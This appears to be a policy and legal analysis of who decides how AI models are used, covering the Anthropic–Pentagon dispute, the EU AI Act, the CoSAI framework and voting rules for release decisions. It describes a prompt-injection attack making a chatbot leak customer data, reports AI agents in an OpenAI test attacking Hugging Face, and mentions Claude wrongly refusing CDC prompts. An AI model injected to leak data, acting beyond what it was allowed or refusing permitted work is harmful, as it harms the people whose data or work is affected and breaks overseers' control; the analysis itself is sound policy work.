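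In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier essential to a mission creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. His argument is strongest where the department cannot quickly replace the supplier. Hegseth's order allowed six months to move away from Claude, which suggests that the department depended on it.

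Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this and later stopped relying on the claim. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but he identified no attempt to stop that use. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to it.

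### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic argued that it knew better than its customer where Claude was unreliable. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing its operational expertise. Anthropic believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. An officer may know far more about warfare than anyone at Anthropic and still not know when the model is likely to misidentify something.

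This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the one on surveillance. Anthropic had a technical concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's engineers may understand what has become possible, but Congress should decide whether to change the law.

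A limit based on reliability should also end once the model is reliable enough, so somebody has to judge when that is. Anthropic has a commercial reason to declare the model reliable early, though its stated values give it a reason to wait longer. The department would be judging a tool it already wants to use. Neither is an obvious choice to make the final decision, and an agreed test with a pass mark would have given them something more definite to negotiate over.

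Anthropic also argued that a company may choose the terms on which it sells. It had announced its limits in advance, and Amodei said it had never objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Limits known in advance interfere less with operations than a right to approve each operation, because the department can plan around them or buy something else.

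On this view the two sides did not need to agree about surveillance or weapons. The department could decide what to do, Anthropic could decide what to sell, and if the two conflicted the contract would end. This rule is simple, but it doesn't settle whose terms apply while the customer looks for a replacement. It also works only if the supplier loses no more than the customer's business by refusing. But in his order Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the transition, and Hegseth's order went well beyond ending a contract.

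### Who could enforce or remove a limit

Anthropic relied on the department to follow its usage policy, because it had no technical means of enforcing the policy once the department was using Claude. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut one down. Safeguards in the commercial version of Claude can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

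Training is different, because before delivering a model, Anthropic can teach it to refuse certain requests. But a request to match a list of names with a list of addresses doesn't necessarily show whether the task is part of mass surveillance. Training can therefore only roughly enforce limits on what a model is used for.

The table sets out what each party could do, based largely on Lin's description of the system.

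| Party | How it could restrict a use | How it could remove a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train refusals into a model, or decline to supply the next one | Change the contract, or train a replacement model |
| Contractor or cloud platform | Stop offering the model | Ask Anthropic for different terms or a different model |
| Department | Set rules for its staff, or reject a model after testing | Disregard the contract, though this would not change what the model refuses |

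An earlier incident shows how a trained or built-in refusal can affect a government user. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The agency was entitled to ask its questions but needed its supplier's help to get answers, and there might be no time for such help during a military operation.

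The department protects itself mainly by testing. It and the cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally, and the department decides when to deploy it. But testing can miss rare faults. If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical requests would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. This supports Michael's concern about opaque models. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the concern was a reason to test all of them and keep a backup.

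### The companies in between

The department obtained Claude Gov through the platforms of partner companies. These companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, but the department, their customer, wanted to remove it. They could satisfy both Anthropic and the department only while the department stayed within the policy, and they had no authority to settle the disagreement.

Hegseth's announcement would have forced companies to choose between working with the military and working with Anthropic. It barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. By then, defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking to stop using it. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food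 and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

The General Services Administration runs USAi, a platform that offers AI models to other federal agencies. On the day of Trump's order, it announced that it would suspend all of Anthropic's models immediately.

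### What the courts decided

The law Lin applied, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk of "an adversary" sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system. She held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Lin thought two of the government's actions were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here".

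The Washington court considered a broader law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even though Anthropic could not reach the model after delivery and may have had good motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

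The courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court's majority concluded that the government excluded Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports. The majority also concluded that the department's failure to follow the required procedure was harmless.

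Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic's petition for a rehearing argues that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This concern is reasonable for AI companies, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some tasks. The department must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority accepted its findings on both points.

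As of 20 November, the full court had not said whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department may exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, while Lin's order protects Anthropic from the wider measures. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

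Neither court decided whether the military should use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin's orders did not require the department to buy from Anthropic, and the appeals court did not require Anthropic to drop its limits. The cases are mainly about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Those powers affect who decides how a model may be used, because a developer that expects a designation to cost it billions of dollars, as Anthropic did, has less freedom to refuse.

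### Wang's division between developer and deployer

Zexun Wang, of the Toronto company Ond Holdings, proposes a general answer in *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026). Developers would decide whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities and would have an emergency veto over catastrophic deployments. The deployer would make the final decision on particular actions, because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. For example, when an AI agent changes a company's payment system, the developer may see only a command, while the company knows whether a mistake could stop its sales.

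Wang compares authority for developers with authority for deployers on six criteria.

| Criterion | What it asks | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the results? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can they distinguish similar actions in different circumstances? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does control survive a change of software or supplier? | Weak | Strong |
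| Evidentiary closure | Is there a lasting record of what they approved and why? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can they see dangerous capabilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does the arrangement avoid concentrating power? | Weak | Strong |

These ratings are Wang's judgements, and he also promotes a control framework, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, that fits them well. It gives each important action a certificate recording its approval and outcome, whichever company's software performs the action. The framework's main advertised advantages are portability and lasting records, so including both as criteria favours his conclusion. Without them, the deployer still does better on three of the remaining four criteria.

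Wang also finds that public guidance in five jurisdictions generally spreads responsibility along the supply chain, though the EU's puts more of it on developers. He cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology executives said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The survey supports his claim that responsibility has become separated from authority, but it could equally justify making developers more accountable. He accepts that some deployers will govern AI badly, but says developers can provide minimum safeguards for everyone.

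Anthropic wanted to exclude two whole classes of use, and Wang's division does not clearly assign that decision to either side. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, so he was not claiming the final say over a particular strike or search. He was also not withholding a model because its capabilities were too dangerous to release.

### When other people bear the harm

Wang's main reason for trusting deployers is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the deployer. If a hospital's AI agent sends a patient's records to the wrong person, the patient is harmed first, and the hospital is harmed only if the patient finds out and can sue, a regulator fines it, or other patients leave.

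Suppose an action would save a deployer $1 million but has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $5 million. If the deployer would have to pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected cost is $500,000, so it expects to gain by going ahead. Even a deployer that knows the circumstances better than the developer and calculates everything accurately would still take the risk.

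Letting the developer decide would not necessarily be better. The developer usually bears even less of the harm and gets little of the benefit, so it might refuse useful actions as readily as dangerous ones. Letting either organisation refuse protects people from harmful actions, because both would have to agree to them. But it does not protect people who are harmed when a model fails to act, such as soldiers who needed a warning.

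In the military case, the people most at risk were Americans under surveillance and bystanders near an autonomous weapon. Elections and courts, which the department can cite as safeguards, protect Americans fairly well when they know what the government is doing. But surveillance is often secret, and foreign civilians cannot vote in US elections. These are reasons to want a limit that the department cannot lift by itself.

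A limit on how a model may be used is easily lost if it depends on a supplier's contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and the people protected by the remaining two had no right to insist on them. According to a press article in the court record, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on the day the department cut ties with Anthropic. One developer's refusal does little to protect third parties if another will supply the same capability without the limit. If Congress wrote the limit into law, it would apply to any model the department bought.

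## Dividing duties by law and by industry framework: the EU AI Act and the CoSAI framework

A law can assign duties to every company in a supply chain, including companies with no contract with each other. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does this for some AI systems. In May 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a voluntary framework with a similar purpose. Both divide the work among companies fairly clearly, but they settle few of the disagreements that can arise during an incident.

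### How a company's role can change under the AI Act

The Act puts most duties on the provider of an AI system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that trains a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, has separate duties as the provider of that model.

In the earlier example, telephone company C's assistant ran on developer A's model and platform B's cloud. Suppose C now buys the assistant from another company, E, which built it on A's model and sells it under E's name. A is the provider of the model, E is the provider of the system and C is the deployer. B has few duties if it only hosts the model. If C instead commissioned the assistant from E and launched it under C's own brand, C would be both provider and deployer.

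The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their purpose, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or judging whether someone is creditworthy. An assistant that answers questions about telephone bills is not high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

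- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

If C started using E's assistant to decide which customers may buy a telephone in instalments, C would become the provider of a high-risk system. E would no longer be the provider of that system. It would still have to give C information and reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

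Putting the duties on the company that changed the purpose is reasonable, because E might not know about the change. But C would then have to correct software that it did not write and perhaps cannot inspect. The Act partly deals with this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on information, technical access and other help. The agreement does not have to name who may switch the model off.

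### When a company has to stop

Suppose instead that E itself sells the assistant for credit decisions, so E is the provider of a high-risk system and C is the deployer. Under Article 20, if E has reason to think the assistant breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. If the assistant endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, E must also investigate the cause and inform the national market surveillance authority, which regulates such systems.

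Under Article 26, if using the assistant as E instructed may create a risk of this kind, C must itself suspend its use and inform E and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, C must tell E first and then the authority. If C cannot reach E, C takes over E's duty to report the incident, in most cases within 15 days. The Act therefore has a default for when the other organisation cannot be reached, unlike the regulations the Karlsruhe controllers were following in 2002.

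C does not need E's agreement to suspend the assistant. The duty to suspend has no exception for collecting evidence, so if A asked C to keep a leaking assistant running for another hour to record the fault, C would have to refuse. However, the duty covers only risks that arise when C follows E's instructions. If C had connected a database against those instructions, Article 26 would not clearly require a suspension, although data protection law would still require C to protect the data.

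The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore have A's model taken off the EU market even if B, C and E wanted to keep using it. But it would need an evaluation before ordering A to reduce a risk, so this power is of little use on the night of a leak.

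Gardhouse and colleagues warn that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention. This might happen after a leak from C's assistant. The national authority is responsible for the assistant and the AI Office for A's model, but at first nobody knows whether the fault lies in that model or in E's software.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

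In 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 20, 25 and 26, to the two dates that Gardhouse and colleagues give.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 |
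| Duty to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Until December 2027, then, Article 26 does not oblige any deployer to suspend a system.

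### One accountable party for each component

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is not limited to high-risk systems. It splits an AI system into five layers and each layer into components, and its main principle is that every component should have "exactly one accountable party". In its example, which is close to C's problem, an attacker uses a hidden instruction (prompt injection) to make a customer service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The table applies the framework to the four companies.

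| Layer | Company | What it answers for in the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | C | Having procedures for incidents |
| Information | C | Classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may access |
| Application | E | Filters, checks on input and controls on access to data |
| Platform | B | Keeping its customers' systems separate, to limit the damage |
| Model provider | A | The model's susceptibility to injection, and documenting its known weaknesses |

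The framework also defines eight roles, which it calls personas. A is a model provider and E is an application developer. B is a platform provider, and if it runs the model itself, it fills that role too. C has the governance role, and its staff are users. The remaining two roles are for companies that supply data and companies that supply software for building agents. The framework has no role for an outside evaluator such as D.

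Organisations often allocate work with a scheme called RACI, which lists who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for the result, who is consulted beforehand and who is informed. CoSAI claims to provide "clear RACI", but its tables use only the first two categories. Other companies either "support" a task or are "not involved". A company that supports a task might have to give advice, lend an engineer or only answer calls.

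The tables also separate being responsible (doing the work) from being accountable (answering for it) in ways that could confuse people during an incident. For an application's safety systems, E is accountable and C is responsible. For a human override, which lets a person stop an autonomous agent, E is responsible for building it and C is accountable for the policy on using it. If the override fails, E and C could each cite a different table to argue that the other is accountable.

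CoSAI's principle is that a single party should be accountable, but at its two highest levels of agent autonomy, the company that supplies the agent platform shares accountability with the application developer. These agents act with the least supervision, so a clear answer about who is accountable would be most useful in these cases.

An example table assigns the power to intervene by severity. Senior operations staff may pause an agent within about a minute of a policy breach, and an "incident commander" may halt it within about ten seconds of a safety violation. For an existential risk, an executive or the chief information security officer decides. A, B, C and E might each have someone with the same job title, and ten seconds is too short to find out whose incident commander is in charge.

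The framework comes close to addressing this in an appendix of prompts that readers can give to an AI system along with the document. One prompt describes the same data leak, asks who owns detection and containment, and requests "an incident command structure with primary/support roles". CoSAI leaves readers and their AI systems to work out that structure, which is the part the four companies would need most.

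CoSAI's plan for adopting the framework is more useful here. In the plan's 90-day second phase, a company adds the responsibility tables to its suppliers' contracts, writes escalation procedures and rehearses incidents with its suppliers. For highly autonomous agents, it also tests the off switch monthly or after every deployment. C could use this work to agree on most of the missing answers. But the governance committee that CoSAI proposes consists of C's own managers, including one in charge of suppliers, so it could not settle a dispute with A or B. The framework also leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts, company policy and law.

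### One leak under both texts

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a message to the credit-decision assistant that E sells, and the assistant starts revealing other customers' addresses and payment histories. The table assumes that the high-risk duties already apply. "No answer" means the text does not settle the point.

| Step | Text | Who must act | Who else may act | Who prevails if two disagree |
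|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | AI Act | C monitors its use, and E collects data on how the system performs | No limit | C may act on its own suspicion |
| Detect | CoSAI | Whoever runs the model, here B, checks its output for disclosures, and users report problems | No limit | No answer |
| Contain | AI Act | C suspends use, and E corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the system | No answer for A or B | C can stop its own use, and the authority can overrule C and E |
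| Contain | CoSAI | E provides the override, and C sets the policy for using it | An incident commander, at an unnamed company | No answer |
| Notify | AI Act | C tells E and the authority, and E tells the authority and other deployers | No limit | Each must report whatever the other thinks |
| Notify | CoSAI | B reports platform incidents, and A publishes the model's weaknesses | No answer | No answer |
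| Resume | AI Act | No answer | No answer | No answer, unless the authority has given an order |
| Resume | CoSAI | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The Act handles a dispute between C and E fairly well. C can suspend the assistant even if E insists that it is safe. If E has reason to think the assistant breaks the rules, E has a legal duty to act, even if C objects on commercial grounds. The authority can order either of them to take corrective action, but it may give them up to 15 working days to comply, which suits a faulty product better than a leak that could expose every customer's data by morning.

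Neither text settles a disagreement that involves A or B. B's engineers may see the attack in the traffic and want to cut off the account C uses. C may object because customers also use the assistant to report stolen telephones. B's right to act depends on its contract with the account holder, which may be E. E may also want A to block the attack in the model itself, while A thinks this would make the model worse for everyone else. The Act requires E to have a written agreement with its suppliers but does not oblige A to make the change within a few hours.

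Neither text requires anyone to warn the other businesses that use A's model, though they may have the same weakness. E must inform the other deployers of its own assistant, but they may be only a small share of the businesses at risk. CoSAI expects A to publish weaknesses but sets no deadline, and it doesn't require C or E to tell A about the leak.

Both texts leave out the decision to resume. E must bring the assistant back into line with the Act, and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the rules. But Article 26 does not specify when C's suspension ends or whether E has to agree. C could restart the assistant an hour later because it believes the attacker has gone. On American offshore rigs, by contrast, one named person decides when work may resume.

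If the assistant only answers questions about bills, the Act's entries in the table no longer apply. That leaves the four companies with their contracts, data protection law and, if they have adopted it, CoSAI's framework.

### Who tells the customers

Data protection law covers part of the notification step whether or not the assistant is high-risk. In the EU and the UK, the controller of the personal data generally has 72 hours to report a leak to the data protection authority. The controller must also tell the people affected if the leak puts them at high risk. A processor has to tell only the controller. C is very probably a controller, but A's role is less certain.

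The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, considered this question in a consultation it opened in August 2024. It concluded that a developer and a deployer are often joint controllers when customers can use the developer's model only through the developer's own service. The developer has already chosen the training data, the model's design and its safeguards, and these choices largely determine what happens to personal data later. The ICO therefore thinks such a developer is unlikely to be just a processor, even if the parties call it one in their contract.

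Developers objected, accepting that they were controllers while building a model but arguing that they had too little influence over its later use. Some conceded that joint control was possible in certain cases. One technology company thought joint control created confusion and preferred contracts with defined roles. An industry body worried that the stronger party would push its obligations onto the weaker one. The ICO kept its position. It had received only 16 responses, and five of the seven respondents who used its survey form agreed with its analysis.

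Joint control requires A and C to agree on who does what, but it does not make them equally responsible for everything. Their agreement could name one of them to notify customers, which would prevent the kind of doubt that followed Irregular's tests. The ICO's analysis allocates duties but does not provide a way to settle a disagreement about whether to shut the assistant down.

### Where the duties should fall

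In *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, the software trade association BSA wants each company's duties to fit its role as a developer, an integrator that builds a model into a product, or a deployer. Companies would then have duties only over what they can see and control. A developer would describe how it trained and designed its model, while the deployer would review outputs, arrange human oversight and handle complaints.

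This is sensible for routine work, and it would stop a law from requiring A to monitor a database it has never seen. It also suits BSA's members that sell AI software, because many of the duties after a sale would fall on their customers. An injection attack does not fit the division well, because it exploits a weakness in A's model to reach data that C holds, using access that E gave the model. Each company controls one of the conditions for the leak, and BSA does not discuss what should happen if they disagree about which condition to change.

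*Responsibility for AI* (Norhashim) describes a roundtable held by AI Singapore, a national research programme, where participants discussed whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. They reasoned that if models are interchangeable and buyers can find out how they work, the developer resembles a steel supplier and should have limited responsibility for the finished product. If the developer's design choices strongly affect the product and only the developer knows about its flaws, the developer is more like a brake manufacturer. By this test, A would have more responsibility for a closed model than for one whose inner workings E could examine.

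The participants saw contracts as useful between experienced companies. Banks, for example, are directly liable for failures of their AI systems, so they negotiate specific terms with developers. Smaller buyers often cannot negotiate such terms. Some participants also suggested continuous monitoring and product recalls. Developers are often best placed to fix a fault that affects many customers, but the group left open whether they should have a duty to monitor how customers use their systems.

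Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would allocate responsibility by each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The regulated business that uses the AI system would remain primarily responsible. This is more flexible than dividing duties by role, because a developer that knew about a weakness and kept it secret would have a larger share. However, establishing who knew and contributed what takes an investigation. A regulator could use these criteria to write duties in advance or to apportion blame afterwards, but E and C could not use them to settle an argument during the leak.

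### What California claims about an agent's acts

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the more basic question of whether anyone can avoid responsibility for an agent's actions because no person ordered them. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General calls the July breach "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The state argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

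OpenAI had described the breach differently. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes its warning that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The two descriptions can both be true, because OpenAI can be responsible for its staff's decisions to remove safeguards and run the test even if none of them ordered an attack on Hugging Face. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to the suit without blaming the agents. He objected that the state appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

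According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

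In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) give some support to the state's argument about foreseeability. They argue that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, even if it could not foresee exactly how the harm would happen. On this view, a company that runs an agent accepts its unpredictability as part of the risk. The support is indirect, because they are promoting their own system for registering agents and the cases they rely on mostly concern negligence, which is not one of California's two claims.

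The court orders California wants may matter more than the money. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents OpenAI reported counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count far more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. Such an order could limit OpenAI's freedom to decide alone how to run dangerous tests.

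A victory for California would not show how to divide responsibility among A, B, C and E, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the test and operated the agents itself. The closest comparison for a deployer is a Canadian case that CoSAI (2026) describes in its announcement of the framework. An airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

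The AI Act would probably not have filled the gap in the Hugging Face case, even if all its duties had been in force. It generally excludes research and testing done before a model or system reaches the market, and OpenAI's test took place at that stage.

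## Rules for breaking a tie and what each one costs

The AI Act and CoSAI's framework leave many disagreements between companies unresolved, so the companies need their own tie-breaking rule. Any such rule makes one kind of mistake rarer and another more common. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of this trade-off.

### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose developer A and evaluator D each judge whether a new model is safe to release. Each can err by approving an unsafe model or by blocking a safe one. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed that an organisation's structure affects how such errors combine. They compared hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with "polyarchies", in which one approval is enough.

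Let a be the probability that a party approves an unsafe release, and b the probability that it blocks a safe one. Assume that n parties have the same error rates and err independently. If all of them must agree, an unsafe release goes ahead only if every party approves it, which has probability aⁿ. At least one party blocks a safe release with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. If one party's approval is enough, an unsafe release goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, and all n parties block a safe one with probability bⁿ.

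When a majority of three decides, an unsafe release goes ahead if at least two approve it by mistake, which has probability 3a²(1 − a) + a³. Replacing a with b gives the probability that the majority blocks a safe release. The table uses invented error rates, a = 0.10 for approving an unsafe release and b = 0.20 for blocking a safe one, and assumes that 50 of every 1,000 proposed releases are unsafe.

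| Rule | Chance that an unsafe release goes ahead | Chance that a safe release is blocked | Result per 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 unsafe go ahead, 190 safe blocked |
| Two parties, both must agree | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.5 unsafe go ahead, 342 safe blocked |
| Two parties, either may proceed | 0.19 | 0.04 | 9.5 unsafe go ahead, 38 safe blocked |
| Three parties, two must agree | 0.028 | 0.104 | 1.4 unsafe go ahead, 99 safe blocked |

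Giving both A and D a veto, instead of letting either approve a release alone, prevents nine unsafe releases and blocks 304 more safe ones. The veto is better if an unsafe release does more than about 34 times as much harm as blocking a safe one (304 divided by 9). If blocking a safe model costs $1 million in delay, that threshold is about $34 million of damage.

That figure depends heavily on how common unsafe releases are. The break-even rises to 176 times if only 1 percent are unsafe and falls to 7 times if 20 percent are. A company could reasonably use a veto for a model with new and dangerous capabilities and let either party approve a minor update.

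With two parties, naming one to decide gives results exactly halfway between those of the other two rules. It is therefore never the worst of the three, and never the best except at the break-even point, where all three do equally well. This makes it attractive to companies that cannot agree on how bad an unsafe release would be.

A majority vote among three parties leads to fewer unsafe releases and fewer blocked safe ones than a single party deciding alone. With these error rates, the three parties should let any one of them proceed if an unsafe release is less than about 7.5 times as bad as a blocked safe one. They should require unanimity if it is more than about 270 times as bad, and a majority if it is in between.

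In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz studied committees that approve a project when at least k of n members vote for it. They found majority rule best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and a project picked at random would break even on average. A larger committee should require more approvals, but the number should grow more slowly than the committee does.

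Extra reviewers also cost money, which is central to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis. If reviews were free, an organisation could keep adding reviewers until it made almost no mistakes. The cost also depends on the order of review. If both must agree and D examines only the models A has approved, D examines 765 of every 1,000. If either may proceed and D examines only the models A has rejected, D examines 235.

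The model assumes the members want the same thing and differ only in judgement, but companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI also have different commercial interests. Suppose one of two parties is so eager to launch that it approves 60 percent of unsafe releases, while the other still approves 10 percent. If either may proceed alone, 64 percent of unsafe releases go ahead. If both must agree, the more careful party can veto releases the other would approve, and the share falls to 6 percent.

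### When the parties make the same mistakes

A second opinion is less useful if the second party tends to be wrong about the same releases as the first. If A and D each have a chance a of approving an unsafe release, and the correlation between their errors is r, the chance that both approve it is a² + r × a(1 − a). Raising r from 0 to 0.5 increases this chance from 1 percent to 5.5 percent, and reduces the share of safe releases that the veto blocks from 36 percent to 28 percent.

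If the correlation is the same for both kinds of error, the break-even stays at 34, but the difference between the rules and the benefit of adding D both halve. With a correlation of 1, D always agrees with A, so adding D has no benefit.

Companies increasingly use language models to check other models, so it matters how alike their mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

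Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. When one model marked another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

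These percentages cannot simply replace r in the formula. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and two reviewers who can only approve or block will always do so. But the percentages suggest that buying a second model from another supplier is weak evidence of independence.

People can also share errors. On the Deepwater Horizon, employees of two companies accepted the same mistaken explanation for a pressure reading. An evaluator that designs its own tests and collects its own data is more likely to catch a developer's mistake than one that rereads the developer's results.

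### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any one party proceed becomes riskier as the number of parties grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe several well-meaning agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic agent therefore decides for all of them, and the more agents there are, the more likely that agent is to be badly wrong.

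In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus an independent random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a single agent will mistakenly act about 16 percent of the time. If p is the chance that a single agent acts, the chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 50 percent for four agents. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased.

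Their historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought it harmless. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can prevent an action. If four parties each hold a veto and each independently has a 20 percent chance of blocking a safe release (b = 0.20), they would block 59 percent of safe releases. Giving everyone aboard a rig the authority to stop work also tends to block safe work.

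Agents can correct for the curse by sharing their evidence or by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of the model, each of two agents should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. But to set the threshold, an agent needs to know roughly how many others could act. A developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous technique may have no idea how many other laboratories have found it.

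A simpler remedy is to agree that one party decides. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a rule that only the tallest person able to act may do so. Height has nothing to do with good judgement, but the rule removes the group's bias towards acting. In a simulated case with five agents, it did almost as well as the more complicated method of adjusting everyone's estimates. Its drawbacks are that nobody corrects the tallest person's mistakes and that people are unlikely to accept it. Bostrom and colleagues prefer deferring to existing laws and institutions.

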